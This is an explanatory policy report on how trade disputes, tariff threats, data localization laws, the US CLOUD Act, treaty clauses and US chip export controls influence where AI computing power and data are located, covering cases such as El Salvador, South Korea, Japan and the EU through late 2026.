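# How trade disputes shape where AI computing power and data are located

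## AI computing power, training data and the laws that decide where they may sit

Computing power, or compute, is the calculation that specialised chips in data centres perform to build and run AI models. Companies choose sites for these data centres based on electricity, land, customers and law. Governments try to influence the choice by taxing imported hardware, refusing permission to export chips to a rival, requiring companies to store or process certain data inside the country (data localization), and shutting foreign suppliers out of public contracts. A trade dispute begins when one state objects to another's use of such measures and threatens or imposes countermeasures.

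### Training and inference

Training builds a model from data by having it predict the next piece of a text, while a program adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, so that the next prediction is slightly better. For recent frontier models, meaning the most capable of their time, this takes around 10^26 calculations, according to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a July 2026 guide from the research group Epoch AI. Nvidia's H800, a data-centre chip, peaks at just under 10^15 calculations a second, and Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that the main phase of training achieves 15% to 35% of that peak. At 25%, a cluster of 100,000 H800s would need about 47 days.

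A training run needs chips, and a single company in Taiwan manufactures almost all of them, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. It also needs electricity. Epoch AI found that the power behind a frontier run had grown 2.2-fold a year and passed 100 megawatts, and it forecast 4 to 16 gigawatts for the largest runs of 2030. The biggest US power plant has a capacity of about 7 gigawatts. Training also requires data and skilled staff, but these cost less and are easier to move, since engineers can supervise a run from another continent. Compute made up 57% to 70% of spending at the three companies for which Epoch AI could break it down (Anthropic and the Chinese firms MiniMax and Z.ai).

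Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs, which produce the released models, accounted for only 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. The estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars, but they suggest that a rule on where final runs may take place would miss most of the computing that led to them.

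Inference means running the finished model to answer a request. Ostrovsky puts a chatbot reply at roughly 10^14 calculations, which makes one frontier training run equal to about a trillion replies. The replies add up, though, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for inference and the other half for research and development.

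Geography constrains training and inference differently. During training, thousands of chips continually exchange results and wait for one another, so they have to sit close together or share very fast links. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) therefore rates the portability of training as low. It rates that of inference as medium, because a company can copy a model to many sites but wants those sites near its users. The ratings are qualitative and come from an engineer at Ciena, which makes optical network equipment. A training run is hard to move once it has started, but before then the company can pick any country with enough chips and power. Nearness to users matters little for a chatbot that takes several seconds to reply, because a signal can cross an ocean and return in a fraction of a second.

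A trained model's weights can be stored as a file, so a company can train in one country and copy the file to data centres in a dozen others. A government that requires its citizens' requests to be handled locally may therefore gain an inference site but no training. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarises research that divides countries into a "Compute North" with enough infrastructure to develop AI, a "Compute South" equipped mainly to run finished models, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful AI capacity.

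### What localization laws usually reach

Language models learn mostly from public web text. Ostrovsky describes the training data of modern models as a significant share of all the text on the internet. Crawlers, programs that download pages automatically, have copied this material for years, and the copies are stored in many countries. A law passed today to keep a country's web pages within its borders would come too late for the pages already copied abroad.

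Developers also train models on licensed data, such as books and news archives they pay for, and on sector data, such as the records that banks, hospitals and telephone companies hold about their customers or patients. Governments can enforce location rules on this data because only a few organisations hold the originals and the state can fine them.

Personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person, overlaps with other types of data because web pages, medical files and chats can all contain it. Privacy laws protect the person regardless of where the data came from, so in principle they can cover scraped text too, but they are harder to enforce against a copy on a foreign server.

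Users' prompts are created only when people use a model. They include whatever the user pastes in, such as a contract or test results, and the provider may keep them and train on them later. The last kind is a trained model's weights, which are a very long list of numbers. Models sometimes reproduce passages of their training text, but nobody can readily identify a single weight as a payment or a diagnosis. Laws about records therefore seldom fit weights, and a state that wants to control them is more likely to treat them as technology and restrict their export.

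In *The nature, evolution and potential implications of data localisation measures*, an OECD study, Del Giovane, Ferencz and Lopez-Gonzalez (2023) counted 96 data localization measures in 40 countries by early 2023. Personal data accounted for 14% of them, business records and financial data for 13% each, public-sector data for 12% and telecoms data for 11%. The rest covered 17 other types, from health records to evidence from judicial investigations. Public web text and model weights are not among the main targets. The count excludes later measures.

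A law that requires payment companies to keep transaction records in the country does not affect a developer training a general model on web text elsewhere, because that training uses no such records. The same is true of health-records laws that apply to hospitals. These laws start to matter when, for example, a bank wants to train a model further on its own transactions, or wants an assistant that looks up customers' accounts. If the records cannot leave the country, the chips and model weights have to be inside it. Localization of this kind therefore brings inference and some specialised training into the country, but does little to attract frontier training runs.

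Some laws cover "important" or "critical" data without defining those words closely, so a developer cannot be sure that a large collection of local text falls outside these categories.

### Four kinds of location rule

The rules differ in how much they forbid. Del Giovane and colleagues collected the first three examples below, and the fourth comes from Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*.

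| Rule | Example | What a foreign AI company can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a copy here | UK company law lets a firm hold its accounts abroad if a copy stays in the UK | Process the data anywhere |
| Process only here | Indonesia's Regulation 71 of 2019, as Del Giovane and colleagues read it, requires storage and processing in Indonesia unless the storage technology is unavailable there | Bring the model and the chips to the data |
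| Transfer only under conditions | Brazil's Resolution 4,893 of 2021 allows financial institutions to use cloud services abroad if, among other things, the central bank has an information-exchange agreement with the foreign supervisor | Take the data out once it meets the conditions |
| Use only providers under our control | The text of the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act sets four tiers of European ownership and localization, according to how sensitive the use is | In the strictest tiers, perhaps only license its model to a local operator |

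A duty to store and process data only at home amounts to a ban on transfer, as the OECD points out, and a transfer condition that nobody can meet has the same effect. Del Giovane and colleagues therefore count only explicit requirements to store or process data locally as localization. *Restrictions to Cross-Border Data Flows*, from the Brussels trade-policy think tank ECIPE, also includes conditional rules, on the ground that they too raise the cost of transfers and can end in localization. This wider definition has no obvious stopping point. Del Giovane and colleagues ask in a footnote whether even a prohibitive tariff would count if it led foreign firms to build locally and so kept more data in the country. The narrow definition is more useful here because it separates legal requirements from commercial reactions to a tariff.

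More than two thirds of the 96 measures required local storage and also banned transfers abroad, which is often stricter than the stated purpose needs. Denmark once required companies to keep their accounting records in the country unless they met conditions for holding them abroad. In 2015 it replaced this rule with a duty to give the authorities access to the records wherever they are kept.

Rules about who controls a provider address a different concern from rules about where its servers are located. At a 2026 privacy conference, Caroline Louveaux of Mastercard described a shift in focus from whether companies can protect data adequately to "who controls the data and the systems" (LaCasse, *Global push for 'digital sovereignty' risks complicating global data flows, innovation*).

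### Three meanings of "located in a country"

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, separate three aspects of who has compute: how much of it is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the chip vendors. A data centre outside Paris can be on French territory while its owner and chip vendor are both American.

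A state can inspect a data centre on its territory, tax it or cut off its electricity. Under the nationality principle in international law, it may also regulate its own citizens and companies abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) therefore calls operators "jurisdictional hooks", and found that US companies run 48%, by investment value, of the 775 data-centre projects it surveyed outside the United States. Chip ownership is even more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The chip vendor's home state has its main leverage at the time of sale, since it can refuse the next shipment but has less control over chips already installed.

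Hawkins and colleagues assign the highest level of sovereignty only to countries with data centres that are within their borders and owned by domestic cloud firms. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports their finding that only the United States, China and a handful of European countries qualify. Even in these countries, jurisdiction is only a legal claim, and Richardson and colleagues stress that turning it into control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between states.

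### The CLOUD Act

Other governments care so much about the operator's home state because of a US statute, the *CLOUD Act* (2018). It requires providers of communication or remote computing services to preserve or disclose customer data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether the data sits inside or outside the United States. Congress passed it after Microsoft refused to hand over an email, held in a data centre in Ireland, that US investigators had sought with a warrant. The Supreme Court was about to decide the case when the law changed, and it declared the dispute moot on April 17, 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement Access to Overseas Data Under the CLOUD Act*.

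The US CLOUD Act covers data that a provider controls, and foreign providers under US jurisdiction can receive orders too. To obtain the contents of communications by this route, officials need a court warrant based on probable cause. The provider then has 14 days to object if it reasonably believes that the customer is neither a US person nor a US resident, and that disclosure would risk breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government". A government qualifies only if it has an executive agreement with Washington under the Act and gives providers similar rights to object. For conflicts with any other country's law, the provider must rely on older common-law arguments about respect for foreign law.

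Under the CLOUD Act, a US warrant can reach prompts that a US company stores in Frankfurt. It can probably also reach model weights that a customer keeps on a rented US cloud, though the Act does not mention them. However, the Act is for gathering criminal evidence and gives the US government no general power to inspect a foreign data centre or switch off its chips.

US vendors have responded with "sovereign" products, which promise customers more local control through location, staffing or ownership. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* surveyed such products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud arm and OpenAI. It found that they can increase domestic control over infrastructure and data but often change the form of a country's dependence on the vendor. Whether such an arrangement would defeat a US warrant depends on whether the American parent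 company can in fact still access the data.

### The instruments of a trade dispute

A tariff is a tax on imports, and tariffs on servers or chips raise the cost of building data centres in the country that imposes them. A Section 301 case, brought under the US Trade Act of 1974, is an investigation of a foreign practice that can lead to tariffs or other measures against the country concerned. Section 232 of the US Trade Expansion Act of 1962 allows tariffs on imports found to threaten national security. An export licence is a government's permission to send a listed product, program or technology abroad, and the government can block a sale by withholding the licence. A procurement ban forbids public bodies to buy from particular suppliers or from suppliers of a particular nationality.

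Tariffs apply to goods entering a territory, export licences work mainly through the chip vendor's home state, and procurement bans usually depend on who the operator is. A Section 301 case can target another state's law, including one on where data must stay or whose cloud a ministry may use.

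## How tariff threats are used against foreign data and cloud rules

A US trade dispute over a foreign data or cloud rule often starts when the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which negotiates trade agreements for the president, lists the rule as a barrier to American exports. An official then threatens a tariff or opens an investigation, and the two governments talk. The other government may change the rule, promise in writing not to adopt similar ones, accept a tariff, or carry on as before. The stages sometimes come in a different order, and the tariff that starts the talks may be unrelated to data.

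### The 2026 list of trade barriers

By law, USTR must send the president and Congress its National Trade Estimate report on foreign barriers by March 31 each year. USTR (2026) released the latest edition on that date. The agency prepares the report with other agencies and US embassies and asks the public for comments, so a company can complain about a foreign rule and may see its complaint in the report. An entry has no legal effect. USTR can list a rule without showing that it breaks an agreement, and does not have to act on it afterwards.

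*The Global Battle for Data Control* (2026), by the Canadian law professor Michael Geist, compares the 2026 edition with the previous one. The 2025 report had 12 country-level headings on data localization and a handful of sections on cloud rules in China, South Korea and the EU. The 2026 report had about 50% more references to cloud and data localization. New sections covered Canada's plan for a government cloud, Japanese subsidies, Bolivian storage rules, Colombian procurement and South Korean limits on foreign clouds that handle sensitive industrial technology. The term "sovereign cloud" appeared for the first time.

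Geist lists 31 places, but the total is a poor measure of how many countries force companies to store data at home because the entries differ so much. Israel, Norway and Switzerland are listed for privacy rules that set conditions on data transfers. Ghana's entry concerns a draft law, Peru's concerns vague provisions that might lead to localization, and Japan's concerns funding for domestic firms. Bolivia is a clearer case, since its decrees require public bodies to store non-public government data in the country by 2030.

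One of the more tentative complaints in USTR's *2026 National Trade Estimate Report on Foreign Trade Barriers* concerns rules that Mexican financial regulators issued in 2021 on electronic payment firms' use of cloud suppliers. USTR objects to the "length, complexity, and uncertainty" of the approval process for US-based cloud services, and suspects that regulators tacitly expect firms to use local computing facilities. It cites no Mexican text that requires this.

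Geist's main criticisms are that USTR's report never mentions the CLOUD Act and that it does not separate security concerns from protectionism, so it lists Canada's proposal alongside Turkey's ban on cloud computing in public institutions. *Heads They Win, Tails We Lose* (Geist, 2026), a shorter column, describes a two-part strategy in which US law secures access to the data and US trade policy then treats other countries' attempts to avoid that access as barriers.

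It is unsurprising that a report listing foreign barriers omits the CLOUD Act, but the Act is the reason for some of the rules. Canada's proposal would exclude any provider subject to foreign laws that allow access to data without Canadian consent, which is plainly aimed at the Act. The Act explains other countries' rules less well. Geist himself dates Russia's general localization regime to 2016, two years before Congress passed the Act. Colombia gave extra points in its cloud tenders to suppliers with data centres in the country, and an American company could earn those points by building one while remaining under US jurisdiction.

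USTR's 2026 report also lists AI policies as trade barriers. According to Public Citizen, a US consumer advocacy group, it again includes the EU's AI Act and adds AI-related policies in five other jurisdictions. Most of the additions are attempts to build a local AI industry.

### Japan, South Korea and El Salvador

Japan set aside ¥72.5 billion to help domestic companies, including Sakura Internet, KDDI and GMO Internet Group, buy GPUs, the processors used for AI, and build sovereign AI infrastructure. USTR complains that the programme largely excludes foreign companies. The subsidy changes who owns the compute on Japanese territory, and probably how much of it there is, but Japan is not requiring any data to stay in the country or stopping foreign cloud companies from selling there. The subsidy may even help American chipmakers at the expense of American cloud companies, which get no share,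 because the recipients will most likely spend much of the money on Nvidia chips.

South Korea's rules go further. Its Cloud Security Assurance Program, the certification a provider needs for public-sector work, requires providers to keep cloud systems and operations staff in the country and use domestic encryption algorithms. According to Geist's summary of the report, no foreign provider has obtained certification at the middle tier or above. USTR also expanded its summary of South Korean barriers from seven pages to ten and added a section on the procurement of AI infrastructure. Asia Business Daily's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers* (2026) describes the section's main example, a May 2025 decision by the Ministry of Science and ICT to limit bids for high-performance GPUs and cloud services to Korean companies.

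At the time of the report, USTR had signed reciprocal trade agreements with nine partners and announced frameworks for deals with nine others, including South Korea and Japan, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026). The frameworks evidently had not settled the complaints about certification or AI procurement.

El Salvador used to require credit bureaus to store credit histories on site. In April 2025 it amended its Credit History Law to remove the localization requirement and let bureaus use the cloud, according to the U.S. Commerce Department's *El Salvador Country Commercial Guide*. USTR considers the change a success and attributes it to American engagement during trade negotiations. Geist thinks Washington wants to repeat the method elsewhere.

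The evidence that American pressure caused the change is weaker than this suggests. El Salvador amended the law nine months before it signed a trade agreement with the United States, while it was passing a series of laws to attract technology companies. It had adopted cybersecurity and data protection laws the previous November, and in 2025 it also passed a law to promote AI. The government therefore had its own reasons to drop a rule that kept credit bureaus off the cloud. The claim that trade talks led to the change comes from the agency that conducted them. American engagement may still have determined the timing.

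The rule also mattered little for AI, since it covered only one kind of financial record. Removing it could do little more than let a credit bureau run an AI model on a foreign cloud.

### The tariffs and their legal grounds

For most of 2025 the administration based its broadest tariffs on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that gives the president economic powers in a declared emergency. A president using it could announce a tariff on almost any country within days, without first investigating a particular practice. That made these tariffs a convenient threat against a foreign tax or data rule, even when the declared emergency had nothing to do with the rule or tax.

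The Supreme Court ended this in February 2026 by ruling that the Act does not authorise tariffs. By April, US customs was preparing a refund system, which JETRO's *US Multilateral Trade and Policy Developments* (2026) covers.

President Trump replaced the lost tariffs with a temporary 10% global tariff. He imposed it under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which addresses balance-of-payments problems and allows a surcharge of up to 15% for up to 150 days unless Congress extends it. A court ruled against this tariff too, in May, but the administration was already working on a longer-lasting replacement under Section 301 of the same act.

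Section 301 is slower because USTR has to open an investigation into a named practice, ask the foreign government for consultations, take public comments and make a finding, normally within 12 months. The practice must be "unjustifiable", "unreasonable" or "discriminatory" and burden US commerce. Under the statute, a practice can be unreasonable without breaking any international agreement if it is otherwise unfair and inequitable, so a data law that complies with every treaty can still be a target. Section 301 also does not cap the tariff rate.

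The first broad set of Section 301 tariffs took effect on July 24, 2026, replacing the temporary 10% tariff. They cover more than 60 countries, which the administration accused of failing to enforce bans on goods made with forced labour (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). These tariffs do not concern digital rules.

The second set of tariffs is still a proposal. On November 25, USTR determined that the policies of 14 economies on "structural excess capacity", meaning factory capacity beyond what demand justifies, were unreasonable and burdened US commerce. The finding is not based on those economies' data and cloud rules. The draft rates in the table below come from Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026). The last column gives the position by August 2026, based on Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg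 and *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions* (2026), a survey of the agreements' digital clauses by CCIA, a trade association of technology companies.

| Economy | Proposed ceiling | Ceiling with a new trade agreement | Reciprocal trade agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 35% | 20% | Framework |
| India | 25% | 17% | Framework |
| Singapore | 20% | 10% | None |
| China | 20% on most goods, 10% or nothing on some | None offered | None |
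| Bangladesh, Cambodia, Indonesia, Malaysia | 18% | None offered | Signed |
| Thailand | 18% | None offered | Framework |
| Taiwan | 15% | None offered | Signed |
| EU, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland | 15% | None offered | Framework |

China Money Network's *U.S. Proposes New Tariffs on China and 13 Other Trade Partners* (2026) lists only the lower figure for Singapore. For China, the new duty would be added to some older ones, bringing the total on certain products above 40%. The tariffs are not yet in effect, and the rates could change. Requests to speak at the hearings are due by January 5, 2027, and USTR has not said when it will decide. Christopher Gundermann of the think tank CSIS argues in *USTR's Overcapacity Findings* (2026) that the tariffs would hurt American efforts to reduce global overcapacity.

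These proposals affect data rules indirectly. By concluding a reciprocal trade agreement, India could lower the tariff on its exports by eight percentage points and Vietnam by fifteen, and the agreements signed so far contain digital clauses. An Indian textile exporter would then benefit from a promise about data or digital taxes that its government made to get the lower rate.

However, the table gives little sign that signing earns a better rate. Malaysia has signed and Thailand has only a framework, yet both face 18%. Taiwan has signed and faces the same 15% as the EU. The prospect of a lower rate may have influenced these governments earlier, when they negotiated the ceilings that the November proposals largely follow, but a government deciding now whether to give up a cloud rule cannot count on a better rate in return.

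One Section 301 case does include digital policy: the investigation of Brazil that USTR opened in July 2025. It covered digital trade and electronic payments along with several unrelated subjects, such as ethanol and deforestation, so it is hard to attribute any part of the resulting tariff to Brazil's digital rules. In November 2026 USTR invited comments on changes to the action it took in the case.

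### The Google fine and the announced EU investigation

American complaints about European digital rules centre on the Digital Markets Act, which imposes competition duties on the largest online platforms, and the Digital Services Act, which regulates how platforms handle illegal and harmful content. Neither law dictates where data is stored, but the European Commission has used the Digital Markets Act to open three investigations related to cloud services. The dispute is also the clearest test of whether a tariff threat can undo a digital rule in a large economy.

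In December 2025 the Office of the US Trade Representative said that US law permitted fees or restrictions on foreign services. It also named European companies that had enjoyed free access to the American market, including the software company SAP and the French AI developer Mistral, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. In June 2026 Trump threatened a 100% tariff on imports from EU countries planning new digital services taxes, which apply to the revenue of large online companies, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*. Washington was also holding talks with the European Commission, and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer had confirmed in April that they were discussing the Digital Markets Act.

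In July, members of Congress wrote to Trump asking for a Section 301 investigation of both laws (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). On July 23 the Commission fined Google €890 million, about $1 billion, for steering users of its search engine and Google Play app store towards its own services. Greer responded that the fine created uncertainty for the EU-US trade deal (Euronews, 2026, *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says*).

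The next day Trump announced an immediate trade investigation in a social media post. He predicted that the EU's penalties against American companies would be "entirely reversed" and that a substantial tariff would follow "at the earliest possible moment".

A Section 301 case normally begins with a formal announcement from USTR rather than a post. When USTR opened a case on German drug prices in June 2026, its announcement named the country, the practice and the question it would decide, which was whether Germany's underpayment was unreasonable or discriminatory and burdened US commerce. Press coverage since August shows no such announcement about the EU's digital laws, and reporters are unlikely to have missed one in a case against a partner of this size. As of early December 2026, Trump has announced the investigation, but USTR does not appear to have opened it, and no tariff is based on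 it.

Two other American actions against the EU are easy to confuse with a digital case. In October USTR began to examine whether the EU's carbon import tax harms American producers, as Law360's *USTR Probes EU Carbon Tax's Impact On US Trade* reported. The 15% ceiling proposed in November concerns manufacturing capacity. If USTR opened a digital case now, it would probably take most of 2027, judging by the capacity investigations, which began on March 11 and took more than eight months to reach a finding.

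So far, the threat has led to talks, but the EU has announced no concession on either law. This may be because of the EU's size, or because the most dramatic threats came after the Supreme Court had removed the quickest way to carry them out. The EU's own plans for cloud providers, which bear more directly on where compute is located, are a separate part of the dispute.

### Treaty clauses on where data may sit

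Because a government that drops a data rule under pressure can bring it back later, US negotiators have tried to write bans on localization into trade agreements. The strictest is in the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), in force since July 2020. Article 19.12 bars member countries from requiring companies to use or locate computing facilities in their territory as a condition of doing business there.

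Article 19.12 has no public policy exception of its own. A government defending a local-server rule would have to rely on the agreement's general exceptions, such as the one for privacy protection, or its national security exception. A separate article on financial services lets a regulator require local facilities if it cannot get immediate and continuing access to a firm's data abroad. The digital chapter also excludes government procurement, so a ministry can require a domestic cloud for its own files without breaching Article 19.12. This gap helps explain USTR's interest in listing procurement rules as barriers.

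The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), whose members include Japan, Canada and Mexico but not the United States, has a similar but softer ban on requiring companies to use local computing facilities. Under Article 14.13, a member may depart from the ban to achieve a legitimate public policy objective, provided the measure is not arbitrary discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade and does not restrict the location of facilities more than the objective requires. A tribunal could therefore examine whether a country needs local servers or whether access to the data would be enough.

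A third model leaves governments to judge their own restrictions. *The Digital Decide*, a study of possible global rules, contrasts the first two agreements with the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, an Asian agreement whose members include China. This agreement also bans members from requiring local facilities, but it recognises that they may have their own measures on the location of computing facilities, for example to protect the security of communications. Each member decides whether its own measure is necessary, and the others cannot dispute measures that it considers essential to its security. The ban is therefore unlikely to stop a government that is determined to require local facilities.

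Even the USMCA ban has limits, as the complaint about Mexico's payment regulators shows. A slow and unpredictable approval process can push a firm towards local servers without any written measure that an arbitration panel could rule against. When a written measure exists, arbitration can work. The United States challenged Mexican restrictions on genetically engineered corn in August 2023, and a neutral panel upheld all its legal claims in December 2024. Mexico declared the measures ineffective in February 2025, almost 18 months after the challenge.

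The United States has changed its position on these clauses. In 2023 it withdrew support for commitments on data transfers and localization in the World Trade Organization's e-commerce negotiations, according to Global Trade Alert, which tracks trade measures. The Biden administration wanted to leave Congress room to regulate large technology companies. The second Trump administration took up the subject again, but through bilateral deals. CCIA lists ten concluded reciprocal agreements, with Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia, Jordan, Malaysia and Taiwan.

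In the *El Salvador - United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, signed on January 29, 2026, El Salvador promises not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against US companies "in law or in fact". It must also not discriminate against US digital services, and must ensure "the free transfer of data across trusted borders for the conduct of business". Annexes add commitments on data storage and transfers. According to Digital Policy Alert's *El Salvador and United States adopted Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, one requires El Salvador to recognise the United States as having adequate data protection, so that companies can send personal data there without further legal justification.

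The wording is looser than USMCA's. The main text has no article on computing facilities and does not define "trusted borders". *Comparing the Digital Trade Provisions in the New U.S. Trade Deals* (2026), a post on a trade law blog, found that most of the agreements use nearly the same language on digital services and that the meaning of "discriminate" is unclear. Malaysia obtained a footnote confirming its right to regulate in the public interest. Bangladesh's version covers digital products but not digital services, so on a plain reading it would leave out foreign cloud providers.

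The El Salvador agreement has no panel to settle disputes. If either side believes the other has broken a promise, it may act under its own law, after consultations "when practicable". Either side may leave with 90 days' notice. Nothing in the agreement prevents either side from imposing additional tariffs to remedy unfair trade practices, protect its economic security, or serve similar purposes.

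El Salvador's agreement with the United States promised it a revised "reciprocal" tariff, but that kind of tariff rested on emergency powers that the Supreme Court rejected three weeks after the signing. The legal publisher Chambers reports that when the forced-labour tariffs took effect in July, most of El Salvador's exports still faced an additional 10% tariff, though certain textiles and agricultural goods kept a zero rate. El Salvador's digital commitments do not depend on a particular tariff level. A government that changes its data law in return for such a deal accepts a fairly durable obligation for a benefit that Washington can alter.

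The agreements may not change much in practice either. CCIA, whose members stand to gain, writes only that the provisions could expand market access "if operationalized".

### The case for Section 301 and the case against it

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, makes the fullest argument for using Section 301 against European digital rules. It thinks the Digital Markets Act discriminates against American companies and that dialogue has been given enough time. ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) describes two long, failed rounds of transatlantic negotiations, one on a trade and investment treaty and one in a joint technology council. It therefore sets out how an investigation of the Digital Markets Act might proceed if the new talks also failed. ITIF welcomed Trump's July announcement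 as notice to Brussels that the United States would not tolerate attacks on its technology firms.

Earlier threats partly support this argument, because they led governments to negotiate but did not end digital services taxes. The first Trump administration opened Section 301 cases against these taxes in Europe and elsewhere, and the cases ended in a deal that avoided tariffs, according to Skadden's *Trump Revives and Expands the Battle Over Digital Services Taxes* (2025). But Public Citizen counts eight jurisdictions with such taxes or equivalents in the 2026 barriers report, including the EU, the UK and Canada, and Trump was making new threats over them in 2026.

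Critics object that the process punishes legitimate regulation. Public Citizen, in its *Comments to USTR on the National Trade Estimate Report*, calls the report a value judgment and complains that for years it has included policies that do not explicitly discriminate against American firms. *The Digital Trade Data Heist* (2026), a paper from the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, extends the objection to treaty clauses modelled on USMCA. Governments restrict the transfer and storage of data for reasons including privacy, national security, taxation and competition in AI, and a broad ban on such restrictions puts all of these aims at risk.

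Much of the disagreement is about what counts as discrimination. A rule that applies only to very large platforms mainly affects American companies, because most such platforms are American. ITIF considers that discrimination, and the phrase "in law or in fact" in the new agreements supports the same reading for digital taxes. The critics argue that a rule that treats companies of the same size alike is not discriminatory just because most of the largest are American.

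The claim of discrimination is much stronger for some of the rules on USTR's list than for others. South Korea's GPU tender was open only to Korean companies, and France's scheme for sensitive government data requires providers to be at least 61% EU-owned. These rules exclude American firms by nationality, so their defenders have to show that ownership itself creates a risk. The CLOUD Act gives them a reasonable argument for secret or sensitive files, but a much weaker one for a contract to supply processors. El Salvador's old credit rule applied to credit bureaus of any nationality, and the objection to it was cost.

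Washington's own data restrictions also complicate its case. Since 2025, Global Trade Alert notes, the United States has limited the export of large sets of sensitive personal data, and of data linked to its government, to China, Russia and four other countries. American officials defend those restrictions on security grounds, and several of the governments on USTR's list give the same reason for theirs.

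## US export controls on chips, remote computing and bulk data

Export licences control which chips can leave a country, whereas tariffs are charged when chips enter one. Since 2022 the United States has used licences to keep its most advanced AI chips from Chinese companies, and more recently to bargain with other countries over how many chips they can have. It now also restricts Chinese companies' ability to rent chips abroad, and the sale of Americans' sensitive data to buyers connected with China.

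### How a chip licence works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security lists the goods, software and technology subject to export controls. Whether an AI chip is on the list depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H200 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The strictest category begins at 4,800, according to the bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). That category also includes chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if they pack enough computing into a small area, because buyers could otherwise get around the limit by linking many small chips.

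The exporter, usually the chipmaker or the company that builds the chips into servers, applies for the licence. Anyone who later ships the chips from one foreign country to another, or passes them to a new user within a country, must also apply. US law covers chips made in Taiwan through the "foreign direct product rule", which applies when the chip's design or manufacture relied on certain American technology, software or equipment.

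Officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments help the bureau review applications. They consider the destination, the buyer, the buyer's ultimate parent company, the quantity and the intended use. Depending on the type of case, the regulations call for case-by-case review, a presumption of approval, or a presumption of denial, which usually amounts to a ban.

The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved H200 sales to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to many conditions. To protect American supply, the exporter must show that the sale will not delay any US customer's order or use factory capacity needed for US customers' chips, and shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of each shipment,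 and the Chinese buyer must screen its own customers. The application must also name any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other places.

### The rules of 2022 and 2023

In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China. It argued that China's military and intelligence services would use AI to design weapons, make decisions faster and carry out mass surveillance. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers the H800, which had the same peak speed as its best chip at the time but slower links to other chips.

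The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) ended those sales a year later by changing the technical limits. To address evasion, it also introduced a worldwide licence requirement for sales to any company headquartered in certain countries, including China, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes. Sales to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore needed a licence, just as sales to its parent in Beijing did. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which a lower control category begins.

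### The diffusion rule

The bureau published the diffusion rule on January 15, 2025, five days before President Biden left office. Earlier rules had listed places and companies that should not receive advanced chips. This one required a licence for exports to every country, with exceptions. It aimed to keep the largest training clusters in countries where theft or resale was unlikely. The rule measures quantities in TPP, and the table shows them as H200 equivalents.

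| Destination | What the rule would have allowed |
|---|---|
| The United States and 18 allies (Canada, the UK, Norway, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand and ten EU members: France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Sweden, Denmark and Finland) | Companies with headquarters in this group could buy without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions |
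| Most other countries | Each buyer could receive about 1,700 H200s a year without a licence. Larger orders needed a licence and counted against a national allocation of about 50,000 H200s up to the end of 2027 |
| Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and also Macau | Officials would presume denial |

The other 17 EU members were in the middle group with India, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. A government in that group could double its allocation by giving Washington security assurances.

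Companies that ran data centres could get more chips by applying for approved status. An approved company from the middle group would have received a separate allocation for each country, rising from about 40,000 H200s in early 2025 to about 320,000 in 2027. The bureau set these allocations to stay about a year behind the cluster size it thought the most advanced models would need.

A company from the United States or an allied country could apply for "universal" status, which limited the share of its computing power that it could put in different places. A US company with this status that owned one million identical chips, including those of its parent and subsidiaries, would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have put up to 250,000 (25%) outside the United States and the 18 allies, with no more than 70,000 (7%) in any one of those countries, so it would have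 needed at least four countries to use the full 250,000. No limit applied to any single ally, so the company could have put all 500,000 of its overseas chips in Norway.

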